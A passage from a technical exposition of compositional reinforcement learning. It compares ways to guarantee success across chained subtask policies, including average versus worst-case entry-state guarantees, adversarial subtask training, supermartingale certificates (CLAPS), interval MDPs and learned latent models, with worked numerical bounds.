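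The algorithm cuts the allowance $\alpha$ into small equal portions. For each vertex and each number of portions spent so far, it stores the best partial route and a sample of the states in which that route ends. The next policy starts from those states. If the allowances $\alpha_i$ of the policies on a route add up to $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}[\max(R_1, \dots, R_m)] \leq \max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_i}[R_i],$$

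where $R_i$ is the loss of policy $i$. This is the same addition of failure allowances that gives a quick estimate for a chain of subtasks, and the algorithm also searches for the best split.

For a route of eight policies in the sixteen-room building, with an allowance of 10%, the method gave individual policies allowances between 0 and 2.3%. It found the same route as an exhaustive search on every benchmark. With fresh sample runs, the loss stayed within the computed level about 91% of the time, against a target of 90%.

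The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the computed level covers at least a fraction $1 - \alpha - \gamma$ of runs, where

$$\gamma = |V| \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2(d+1)^2 |V|^2}{\delta}}$$

for $|V|$ vertices, $d$ portions and $n$ samples. A four-segment graph has 13 vertices. With 100 portions, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.39, so the theorem guarantees a coverage of only 51%. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples.

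Shabadi and Alur also prove that the chosen route gets close to the best one as the samples and portions increase, provided the losses of different policies are independent. In the lava example they are not independent, because the loss in $C$ depends on the door through which the agent entered. The algorithm keeps only one partial route for each vertex and allowance, so it can make the same mistake as DiRL.

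### How this compares with requirements fixed in advance

| | ICRL | DiRL | LSTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subtask's training ends | when it no longer has the largest gap, or at its budget | after a fixed number of steps | when its success rate reaches $\eta$ and levels off |
| The whole run ends | when the predicted success exceeds the target, or no route can reach it | when the search visits a final vertex | when the last edge on a route is learned |
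| Bound for the whole task | product of required probabilities, for any entry states | product of success rates, for the states that this route produces | $\eta^k$ for $k$ subtasks, for the states that this route produces |
| Reuse of a policy on another route | the old test still applies | needs a new test | needs a new test |

ICRL is the only one of the three whose stopping rule refers to the whole task. DiRL would return the route with a 0.745 success probability even if the task required 0.95. A designer could add the 0.95 target by ending the search when the nearest unvisited vertex is more than 0.051 away. In the worked example, the search would then end after three policies, because $C$ is at 0.071 and $B$ at 0.105. This rule could occasionally end the search too early, since a less reliable way into a room may leave the agent better placed for the next edge.

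DiRL does not favor routes with few subtasks. In the labyrinth, it would have trained nothing beyond the upper lava room once that room's policy scored 0.88, because the goal is nearer by the route without lava. This would have saved only a modest amount of training, because most of ICRL's training on the lava route went to the lava room, and DiRL would have trained a policy for that room too.

The clearest difference is in reuse. The policy for $C \to G$ has a measured success rate of 0.80 from $A$'s door. If a new task brings the agent in through $B$'s door, that rate no longer applies, and the policy may never have been trained there. A designer would have to test it again from the new arrival states, as Shabadi and Alur do for every route they consider, and perhaps retrain it. ICRL trains its policies from states drawn from the whole entry set, so they can be reused on different routes,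 but they also have to learn to start from states the agent may never reach on a given route.

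## Must a policy succeed from every entry state or only on average?

DiRL's success rates are averages over the states in which one route leaves the agent, whereas a subtask contract must hold from every entry state. This stricter guarantee is much harder to check.

### Two guarantees with the same number

Write $\sigma(s) = \mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T} \mathcal{F} \mid \pi)$ for the probability that a policy started in state $s$ reaches its exit set in time. A *uniform guarantee* bounds the lowest of these probabilities over the entry set $\mathcal{I}$:

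$$\inf_{s \in \mathcal{I}} \sigma(s) \geq p.$$

An *average-case guarantee* names a distribution $d$ over the entry states and bounds the mean:

$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{I}} d(s)\, \sigma(s) \geq p.$$

("Uniform" in the first name means "the same for all states". It has nothing to do with drawing test states uniformly at random, which is one possible choice of $d$.)

A uniform guarantee implies the average-case guarantee for every entry distribution $d$. The converse also holds, because for any entry state $s$ we can choose the $d$ that always picks $s$. The mean is then $\sigma(s)$, so $\sigma(s) \geq p$. A contract with a uniform guarantee therefore covers every possible predecessor.

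If the route is fixed and the policies are frozen, each policy only needs to succeed on average. The proof of Theorem 1 averages $\sigma$ over $\alpha$, the distribution of states in which the earlier subtasks leave the agent, so an average-case guarantee with $d = \alpha$ is enough for that route. The guarantee may no longer hold if someone retrains an earlier policy, because that can change $\alpha$.

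A policy's average success rate can be useless for predicting how it performs after another policy if the average is taken over the wrong distribution of entry states. Suppose an entry set has 100 states, and a policy always succeeds from 99 of them and never from the last. If entry states are drawn uniformly, the policy's true success rate is 0.99, and it scores at least 0.99 in about 65% of tests with 300 runs. But if the preceding policy always completes its own subtask and always stops in the one bad state, a high-level model that uses this average predicts a success probability of 0.99 for the pair when the real probability is 0.

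Recording the entry state of each failed run would show that every failure starts from the same state. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.99 average success rate.

The example is extreme, but learned policies do tend to settle on a few paths, and a reward that favours quick crossings pushes them towards the nearest exit state, which may be a poor place to start the next subtask.

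### When the handover differs only somewhat from the test

Let $k$ be a number such that no entry state is more than $k$ times as likely at the handover as in the test, so that $\alpha(s) \leq k\, d(s)$ for every $s$. Then

$$\sum_s \alpha(s)\,(1 - \sigma(s)) \;\leq\; k \sum_s d(s)\,(1 - \sigma(s)).$$

The left side is the failure rate in operation, and the right side is $k$ times the failure rate under the test distribution. With $k = 5$, a policy that fails 1% of the time under the test distribution fails at most 5% of the time in operation.

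The loss compounds over a chain. Five subtasks, each with an average success probability of 0.99, would guarantee 0.951 overall if the entry states in testing were distributed like those at the handovers. With $k = 5$ at every handover, including the start, the guarantee drops to $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$. Raising it back to 0.95 requires an average failure rate of at most about 0.2% per subtask. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 1,467 runs without a failure for each subtask, compared with 293 if the distributions matched.

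If an entry set has $n$ states and the tester draws them uniformly, $k$ is at most $n$, because no state's probability at the handover can exceed 1. In the example with 100 states, $k$ is 100 and the failure rate rises from 1% to 100%, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about $\alpha$.

Continuous regions have no such ceiling. In the ball version of the labyrinth, a subtask ends as soon as the ball enters the exit region, so at the handover the ball is near its edge in position or speed. But the next policy's test draws starting states from the whole region. If the layer where handovers happen makes up a tenth of the region, $k$ is at least 10.

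Once the earlier policies exist, a tester can reduce $k$ with little extra work by drawing half of the test states from recorded handovers and the other half uniformly from the entry set. Each handover state is then at least half as likely in the test as in operation, so $k$ is at most 2 for the current route. The uniform half still covers the rest of the entry set in case another route needs it.

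### What the main experiments measured

Theorem 1 needs a guarantee that holds from every entry state, but the main experiments drew their test states at random from the entry sets and so measured average success. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case estimates are rough, particularly for the ball, where each subtask has uncountably many entry states.

A policy's average success rate over entry states overestimates its success rate from the worst entry state, unless the policy does equally well from every state. Running more trials doesn't remove this error, because an average is never below the minimum.

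Neary and colleagues also expect any better estimate to improve the performance of their training loop, ICRL. A better estimate would make the guarantee sounder. But estimates of the true worst case would be lower than the current ones, so ICRL would train for longer and might report that a task it now solves is infeasible.

Klukas and Neary write that Hoeffding's inequality can account for the limited number of runs, but that certifying the worst case also requires bounds that hold uniformly over the entry set. They don't provide such bounds.

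How much this matters varies by task. In the grid labyrinth, the close match between predicted and measured success rates suggests that the agent's arrival states were about as good as the average entry state. This evidence applies only to the routes and policies in that experiment, not to a rearranged labyrinth, where ICRL relies most heavily on old tests.

### Testing every entry state

If the entry set is finite, a tester can test each state separately. Certifying a success probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence takes 299 runs from each state with no failures. The tester doesn't have to divide the error probability among the states because they must all pass, as with the subtasks of a chain.

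With 20 entry states, this takes 5,980 runs for one subtask. Random sampling doesn't reduce that number. Since $k$ is at most 20, an average failure rate of 0.05% would also guarantee a success probability of at least 0.99 from every state, but certifying that rate takes 5,990 runs.

If each of the five subtasks on the labyrinth's final route has ten entry states (an illustrative number) and must succeed with probability 0.9898, the test takes $5 \times 10 \times 293 = 14{,}650$ runs. At up to 100 steps each, these runs could take almost 1.5 million steps, about as many as all of training.

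A designer who knows the transition probabilities can skip the sampling altogether. Let $v_t(s)$ be the probability of reaching the exit set within $t$ steps from $s$. It is 1 for exit states at every $t$, it is 0 for all other states at $t = 0$, and otherwise

$$v_{t}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v_{t-1}(s'),$$

with lava states fixed at 0. After $T$ rounds, $v_T(s)$ equals $\sigma(s)$ for every state at once, and the smallest value over the entry set is the exact worst case. For 1,600 states, three actions with three outcomes each and 100 rounds, this takes about 1.4 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. It would have been an easy check on the grid labyrinth experiments.

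Neither approach works for the ball. A test from one starting position and velocity does not establish what will happen from nearby ones, because a small sideways shift in the starting position can determine whether the ball gets past an obstacle or gets stuck.

### Training against an adversary

Tests can expose a bad handover state, but they don't stop the earlier policy from ending there. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu et al., 2023) addresses this during training. In one example, a small-scale racing car has to drive any track built from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each kind of segment is a subtask with its own policy. If each policy learns only to reach the end of its segment, the car may arrive close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment hard to complete.

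They set up training as a game between two players with opposite interests. The first player controls the car until it reaches the exit set of the current subtask $c$. The second player, the adversary, then picks the next subtask. The first player tries to maximise the total discounted reward and the adversary tries to minimise it. Leaving out a conversion of coordinates between segments, the value of a state while subtask $c$ is under way is

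$$V(s,c) = \max_a \Big[ R_c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V(s',c) \Big],$$

where $R_c$ is the reward for the subtask and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the agent reaches the exit set, the value becomes

$$V(s,c) = \min_{c'} V(s,c').$$

An exit state is thus worth only as much as the hardest subtask that could follow from it. As an invented example, suppose a room has a wide exit. From its left half, the policies for going left, up and right in the next room succeed with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. From its right half, all three succeed with probability 0.97. If values were success probabilities, the left half would be worth 0.60 and the right half 0.97, so training would favour the right half even if it took a few more steps to reach.

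The value of the game is a lower bound on what the policies achieve on any fixed sequence of subtasks. The adversary in the game is stronger than a fixed sequence, because it chooses each subtask after the agent has arrived.

For finite sets of states and actions, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, converges to the solution of the game. They also give two algorithms for continuous states, both based on Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions.

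ROSAC trains the policies on runs through whole sequences of subtasks. At each handover, it usually picks the subtask with the lowest estimated value from the current state and sometimes picks one at random, so it needs no separate adversary network.

AROSAC trains the policies in parallel. Each training episode covers one subtask and ends with a reward equal to the estimated value of the hardest next subtask. AROSAC adds the handover states to a pool from which later episodes start.

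In the experiments, a simulated robot had to pass through up to five rooms, leaving each by the left, right or upper exit, and a car had to complete up to 25 segments. The car's policies saw only the 1,081 readings of a laser distance sensor. Jothimurugan and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on random sequences and on sequences found by searching for those most likely to fail. They report the success rates only as curves, averaged over ten training runs for the rooms and five for the car. ROSAC and AROSAC both outperformed all four baselines in both environments, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC.

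The DAGGER baseline differs from AROSAC mainly in lacking the final reward. Like AROSAC, it starts practice runs from collected handover states, but its policies couldn't complete long sequences. In the rooms, the robot sometimes arrived in the left half of an exit, from which the right exit of the next room is hard to reach. Practising from handover states is therefore not enough if the earlier policy keeps ending in difficult ones. DiRL has the same weakness because it doesn't reward a policy for ending in a state that is good for the next one.

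Jothimurugan and colleagues also tried a version of ROSAC that picks the next subtask at random during training but keeps the minimum in the value estimates. It also learned good policies but needed more steps, so the minimum seems to matter more than the adversary's choice of subtasks during training.

The adversary controls only the order of the subtasks. It can't choose the state within the exit set where the agent arrives or change the environment's transition probabilities. The training objective is therefore the worst case over subtask sequences but the average over states. If a designer later replaces one policy with another that ends in different states, the remaining policies may start from states they weren't trained on.

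The method also provides no required probability and no certificate. For the rooms, a tester could run all $3^5 = 243$ sequences of length five, but the car has up to $5^{25} \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$ sequences of 25 segments, so any test has to search for the worst one and may miss it.

A designer could bring the game closer to a subtask contract by also letting the adversary pick the entry state. The policies would then train partly on states that no earlier policy ever produces, perhaps leaving less training time for common ones.

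### Proving a bound for a whole region

A proof can cover infinitely many entry states. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, present CLAPS, an algorithm that trains a neural network policy for each subtask together with a certificate for it. The system has to have the form

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), \omega_t),$$

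where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $f$ is a known function and $\omega_t$ is random noise with a known distribution. Each subtask is a reach-avoid task, in which the agent must reach a target region without entering an unsafe one.

The certificate is a function $V$ that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. It must meet four conditions for some constants $\lambda > 1$, $\delta > 0$ and $\gamma < 1$:

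- $V$ is never negative, and it is at least $\delta$ outside the target.
- $V$ is at most 1 in every entry state.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where $V$ is at most $\lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at most $\gamma V$.

A function like this is called a reach-avoid *supermartingale*, where "supermartingale" means a random quantity that doesn't grow on average. Like the betting score in the sequential test, $V$ starts at 1 or less and doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$. The agent can't wander forever, because $V$ keeps shrinking on average but can't fall below $\delta$ outside the target. The policy therefore succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$ from every entry state, which is a uniform guarantee.

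Žikelić and colleagues prove a sharper version of this bound. Suppose that $V$ needs at least $N$ steps to climb from 1 to $\lambda$. Since $V$ shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ per step on average, $V/\gamma^t$ still doesn't grow on average. A run that reaches the unsafe region after $N$ or more steps would take this larger quantity to at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$, so the success probability is at least

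$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}, \qquad N = \left\lfloor \frac{\lambda - 1}{L_V\, \Delta} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the longest distance the agent can move in one step, and $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$, the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance.

Their numerical comparison makes the improvement look larger than it can be. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $L_V = 5$, they calculate that $\lambda = 100$ raises the proven probability from 0.99 to 0.9987. But their test environment is a square with sides of length 3. With $L_V = 5$, $V$ can rise by at most 30 across it, even with distance measured along the axes, so it can't reach 100. In general, $N$ can't exceed the distance from the entry states to the unsafe region divided by $\Delta$, which is at most 60 steps in this square. Since $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$, the sharper bound removes less than half of the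 failure probability the old one allowed.

Neither bound includes a time limit, which a subtask contract needs. The same conditions can supply one. The part of the expected value of $V$ that comes from runs still under way after $T$ steps is at most $\gamma^T$, and $V$ is at least $\delta$ in each of those runs. The chance that a run is still under way is therefore at most $\gamma^T/\delta$, and

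$$\mathbb{P}(\text{success within } T \text{ steps}) \geq 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda} - \frac{\gamma^T}{\delta}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a limit of 1,000 steps weakens the guarantee by only 0.4 percentage points, but a limit of 400 steps leaves no guarantee.

### How CLAPS combines the proofs

CLAPS works on the abstract graph of a SpectRL formula. It goes through the vertices in an order in which every edge points forward. For each edge from $u$ to $v$, it searches for the highest probability $p_{uv}$ that it can prove, by repeatedly halving the range of candidate values and trying to train a policy with a certificate for each. It then records the best proven probability of reaching $v$:

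$$\mathrm{Prob}(v) = \max_u \; p_{uv}\, \mathrm{Prob}(u).$$

If $\mathrm{Prob}(u)$ is already below the requirement for the whole task, CLAPS skips the edges out of $u$, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the product.

Each $p_{uv}$ holds from every state in the region of $u$, so it doesn't matter which edge brought the agent there. The best route to $u$ is therefore also the best start for any longer route through $u$, which isn't the case with DiRL's success rates. The drawback is that each proof has to cover the worst state in the region, even if the chosen route never leads to it.

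### What CLAPS proved

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a nine-room task where the agent takes small steps with random noise and must not touch the walls. They first tried to train and certify one policy for the whole task. That policy occasionally hit a wall, and the procedure found no certificate.

CLAPS then tried to certify a policy for each edge between rooms separately, with a limit of four hours per edge. It certified nine edges, with lower bounds on the probability of success between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best route uses three policies with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gives a bound of 33.0% for the whole task. CLAPS couldn't certify one edge on the simplest route, which goes through the bottom-right room.

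A proven 33% is far from what a subtask contract usually requires. To guarantee a success probability of 0.95 over three subtasks, each would need a proven failure probability of at most 1.7%, but the proven values on the route are between 25% and 39%. The three policies probably perform much better than this, since none of their plotted runs touched a wall. If so, much of the shortfall comes from the certificates, and Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that CLAPS doesn't guarantee tight bounds or even that it will find a policy.

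CLAPS also needs much more information than ICRL. ICRL can train and test with only a simulator, whereas CLAPS takes the function $f$ and the noise distribution as inputs, and $f$ must be continuous on a bounded set of states. A ball bouncing off a wall violates the continuity condition because its velocity changes abruptly on contact.

Certificates also become harder to check as the number of dimensions grows, because their conditions must hold at every point of a continuous region. If $V$, $f$ and the policy have known Lipschitz constants, a checker can test slightly stricter conditions on a fine grid to cover the gaps between grid points. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the two-dimensional nine-room task, 100 million for the four-dimensional ball task, and $10^{50}$ for the 25-dimensional robot arm task. By comparison, certifying an average success probability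 of 0.99 takes 299 runs without a failure in any number of dimensions.

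## How much of the guarantee survives errors in the estimates?

CLAPS proves a success probability for each subtask, but most designers only have estimates from test runs. If an estimate is too high, the contract built on it doesn't hold, and the high-level model may also overestimate the success probability of the whole task. A short calculation gives an upper bound on that overestimate.

### The loss per subtask

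Suppose the model uses a success probability $p_c$ for subtask $c$, but the policy's real success probability from its worst entry state is $q_c$. Theorem 1 still holds with $q_c$ in place of $p_c$, so the guarantee weakens by the amount the model's result drops after this substitution.

Let $V(\tilde{s})$ be the probability of reaching the goal from high-level state $\tilde{s}$ with the assumed numbers, and $W(\tilde{s})$ the probability with the real ones. For a fixed high-level policy $\mu$, the difference splits into two parts:

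$$V(\tilde{s}) - W(\tilde{s}) = \sum_c \mu(\tilde{s},c) \Big[ (p_c - q_c)\, V(\mathrm{succ}(c)) + q_c \big( V(\mathrm{succ}(c)) - W(\mathrm{succ}(c)) \big) \Big].$$

The first part is the loss at the current subtask. The second is the loss at later subtasks, which matters only if the current one succeeds. Applying the equation again to the second part, and so on to the end of the route, leaves one term $(p_c - q_c)\,V(\mathrm{succ}(c))$ for each subtask that the system starts. No $V$ exceeds 1. So if every policy falls short by at most $e$, and $N$ is the number of subtasks started in a run,

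$$V(\tilde{s}_I) - W(\tilde{s}_I) \leq e \cdot \mathbb{E}[N].$$

On the labyrinth's final route, five subtasks with an estimated success probability of 0.99 each give an estimate of 0.951 for the whole route. If each policy's true success probability is 0.98, the route succeeds with probability 0.904, which is 0.047 lower. The system starts $1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + 0.98^3 + 0.98^4 \approx 4.80$ subtasks on average, so the bound on the loss is $0.01 \times 4.80 \approx 0.048$. Assuming that it always starts all five gives a simpler bound of 0.05.

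The bound is looser for long chains. With fifty subtasks, the success probability falls from 0.605 to 0.364, a loss of 0.241, while the bound on the loss is 0.318. The bound overstates the effect of an early error, because many of the runs that the error ruins would have failed later anyway.

An error in the estimate for a subtask off the chosen route doesn't affect that route's guarantee, but it can make the planner choose the wrong route. Suppose every subtask estimate is within $e$ of the subtask's real success probability and no route has more than five subtasks. The chosen route's real success probability is at most $5e$ below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best route's estimate, which is at most $5e$ below the best route's real success probability. So the chosen route's real success probability is at most $10e$ below the best route's.

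### Interval MDPs

A designer can also put the uncertainty into the model itself. An interval MDP gives each transition a range instead of a single probability. For every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, it states a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, and the real probabilities may be any that satisfy

$$L(s,a,s') \leq P(s,a,s') \leq U(s,a,s') \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') = 1.$$

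A robust MDP is the general case, where the possible probabilities may form a set of any shape. Planning in either model usually means looking for the policy with the best worst-case performance. Researchers describe this as a game against "nature", an imagined opponent that picks the least favourable probabilities the model allows.

Robust value iteration solves the game. It starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and repeats the update

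$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P} \; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_n(s').$$

Ordinary value iteration is the same without the minimum. For probability ranges, the minimum is easy to find. Every outcome first gets its lower limit, then the remaining probability goes to the outcomes in order from lowest value to highest, with each one reaching its upper limit before the next gets more.

This example shows one update, with invented numbers, for a subtask with three outcomes. The agent may leave the room by the intended exit, leave by a wrong exit but still be able to reach the goal by a worse route, or fail.

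| Outcome | Range | Value of the outcome | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended exit | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Wrong exit | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Failure | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The lower limits add up to 0.95, which leaves 0.05 to hand out. Failure has the lowest value, so it takes 0.03 and reaches its limit of 0.04. The wrong exit takes the last 0.02. The updated value is

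$$0.92 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.60 + 0.04 \times 0 = 0.898.$$

With point estimates of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, the same subtask would have a value of 0.917.

Other standard planning methods, such as policy iteration, also have robust versions. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) is about a kind of interval MDP that limits how far each probability may lie from a central value. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the size of the model and not on how many digits its probabilities have.

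The worst case is reliable only if all the ranges contain the true values, so the tester must divide the error probability among them. If the tester keeps adding runs and replanning, the ranges must also hold at every stage. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this second requirement with the same kind of interval that lets a tester stop a single test at any time.

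### When the lower bounds are enough

Neary and colleagues' high-level model doesn't need any of this machinery. A subtask there either reaches its one successor or enters a failure state that nothing leads out of. If its success probability lies between $l$ and $u$, the update is

$$\min_{l \leq p \leq u} \big[\, p\, V(\mathrm{succ}(c)) + (1-p) \cdot 0 \,\big] = l\, V(\mathrm{succ}(c)).$$

The worst case is always the lower limit, so ordinary planning with the lower confidence bounds gives the same answer as the robust version.

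Using lower bounds instead of raw success rates can still change the route. Suppose one policy succeeded in all of its 30 test runs and another in 2,970 out of 3,000. The first has the higher raw success rate (1.00 against 0.99), but the second has the higher lower bound at 95% confidence (0.986 against 0.905).

The upper limits are useful for deciding when to stop testing. If each policy on the five-subtask route fails three times in 300 runs, and a 5% error probability is divided among the ten limits, each policy's success probability lies between 0.964 and 0.999, and the whole route's lies between 0.83 and 0.99. A tester could accept the route if its lower limit were above 0.95 and drop it if its upper limit were below 0.95. Neither is true here, so the route needs more test runs.

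Ranges start to matter when a subtask has several useful exits. In the three-outcome example, a model with a single successor would count the wrong exit as a failure and give the subtask a value of $0.92 \times 0.95 = 0.874$ instead of 0.898. The lower value is safe, but it leaves out runs that take the wrong exit and could still reach the goal.

They also matter when the system can recover from a failure. If a rescue policy gave failure a value of 0.70, the wrong exit would become the worst outcome and receive the spare probability first, changing the worst case to 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The worst-case probabilities depend on what happens after each outcome, so no single pessimistic set is right for every plan.

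### When one policy serves several places

Robust value iteration assumes the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, keeps each update small but ignores links between the ranges, such as those that arise when one policy serves two rooms.

In a chain with one success outcome per subtask, this does not weaken the guarantee, because the worst case for the shared policy is that its success probability is at its lower limit in both rooms, and this can happen in both rooms at the same time.

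Treating the errors in each room as independent loosens the guarantee when the same unknown helps in one room and hurts in another. Suppose a policy leaves any room by the left door with probability $v$ and by the right door otherwise, and tests show only that $v$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. To follow a route through two such rooms, the agent must go left in the first and right in the second. The real success probability is $v(1-v)$, which is at least 0.24. If $v$ can differ between the rooms, the worst case is $v = 0.4$ in the first and $v = 0.6$ in the second, so the robust value is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. This is a valid lower bound, but it is a third below 0.24.

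*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) measures a similar loss. A factored MDP describes a state by several components, such as the positions of different aircraft, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the components' probabilities. Many joint moves therefore depend on the same few unknown probabilities. A planner can try every combination of these probabilities' extreme values, which is accurate but slow. Interval arithmetic is faster. It multiplies the ends of the probabilities' ranges to give each joint move its own range, but it ignores the fact that joint moves share unknowns.

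The table gives results for the paper's aircraft model, which has 11,153 states and about 1.26 million transitions. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of uncertainty.

| $\varepsilon$ | Robust value, all combinations | Robust value, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, trying all combinations took 2,569 seconds and interval arithmetic took 4.4 seconds. A third method, which uses McCormick envelopes, took 41 seconds and matched the results of trying all combinations to two decimals at every $\varepsilon$. McCormick envelopes are linear bounds on the product of two unknowns. An exact solver uses the same kind of bounds when it divides the required probability among subtasks.

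Even the accurate method loses most of the guarantee when the ranges are wide. An uncertainty of 0.1 reduces the guarantee to 0.04, so collecting more data would help far more than better planning. The paper also covers learning such models from data, where the ranges narrow as more samples are collected.

### A learned model inside each room

All of these methods describe a subtask only by its success probability or a few outcome probabilities. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, by Delgrange and colleagues, instead learns a simplified model of what happens inside each room and bounds the model's error. The designer supplies a map of the rooms, and the learner needs only a simulator for each room.

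The simplified model, called a latent model, is an MDP with finitely many states. A learned function $\phi$ maps each real state $s$ to a latent state $\phi(s)$, and the policy chooses actions based only on the latent state. Delgrange and colleagues train the policy and the model together. Because the latent model is small and its probabilities are known, standard algorithms can compute the policy's success from every latent state.

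The quality of the model depends on its *transition loss* $L_P$, the average distance between the real distribution of the next latent state and the one that the model predicts, taken over the states that the policy visits. For a real state and an action, this distance is the total variation between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Delgrange and colleagues measure success as a discounted value, so a run that reaches the goal after $n$ steps counts as $\gamma^n$ instead of 1. If $V$ is the real value and $\bar{V}$ the latent one, then on average over the visited states

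$$\mathbb{E}\,\big| V(s) - \bar{V}(\phi(s)) \big| \leq \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound resembles the one for subtasks, but with steps in place of subtasks. Each step adds an error of at most $L_P$ on average, and discounting limits the number of steps that count to about $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a run from the room's starting states, the bound becomes $L_P / (\xi\,(1-\gamma))$, where $1/\xi$ is the average length of a run.

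### Why the numerical bound is so weak

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the first bound multiplies the loss by 99. The reported upper bounds on the loss lie between 0.32 and 0.78 for the four directions in which a policy can leave a room. The smallest gives an error bound of 31.7 for a value between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005.

Part of the problem is how Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss. They simulate the policy, average the probabilities that the latent model gave to the next states that occurred, and subtract that average from 1. Apart from sampling error, this never understates the loss, but it can overstate it badly. If a room's next state depends on a fair coin flip, a perfect model gives each possible next state a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 when the true loss is 0. With the labyrinth's 10% chance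 of a failed action, the estimate for a perfect model would be about 0.19. Both test environments have randomly moving adversaries, so a large estimate may reflect randomness in the room more than a poor model.

The estimate is too high by design, and simulating more steps would make it more precise without correcting this bias. Sampling error falls within 0.01 at 95% confidence after 14,979 simulated steps.

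### The unknown entrance distribution

A training loss is an average over the states the agent visits during training. Connecting the rooms changes the distribution of entry states, which changes the average. An earlier version of *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* warns that, in the worst case, the loss in the assembled system could be completely unrelated to the training losses.

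The remedy relies on the distribution of starting states that the method learns for each door after training. The error of this distribution, the *entrance loss* $L_I$, is again an average total variation. If training in each room also covers every state that the agent visits there in operation, the error for the whole task is at most

$$\frac{L_I + K \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[L_P^{R,d}\big]}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)},$$

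where the average runs over rooms $R$ and exit directions $d$, and $1/\xi$ is now the average length of a run through the whole map. The error therefore vanishes as the losses do, although each room's model comes from separate training.

The published theorem establishes only that a suitable constant $K$ exists. The earlier version gives a formula for $K$ when the same entry states are possible in training and operation. Its main factor is the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in training and in operation, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 2 and 1,600 states, that factor is $2^{1600}$, which has 482 digits. By comparison, when a tester measures a policy's failure rate directly, a ratio of 2 at most doubles that rate at the handover.

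The planner then works on a small model whose states record which room the agent is in and which door it came through. The door can be essential, as in one example where the agent must leave a room upwards if it entered from one side and to the right if it entered from another, because each policy is dangerous from the wrong door. DiRL can't represent this because it keeps only one best way into each room. The latent model also lets the planner compute a policy's value from a new door without new test runs, whereas a subtask contract has to use the worst entry state.

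### What the learned models predicted

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in rooms from the video game Doom, where the agent sees images. They trained only four policies, one for each direction, and reused them and the latent models unchanged as they added rooms and adversaries. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Environment | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
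|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

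All three Doom predictions lie within the reported spread of the observed values, and they follow the fall in performance as adversaries are added. Since the latent models didn't change, the learned distribution of starting states must account for the change in the predictions.

The grid predictions are much too high. Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed discounted value and the success rate. This test is weak, since any number from 0.010 to 0.70 would pass it in the second row. An observed value of 0.010 with a success rate of 0.70 means that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. A controller that always reached the goal in 83 steps would get the predicted value of 0.434.

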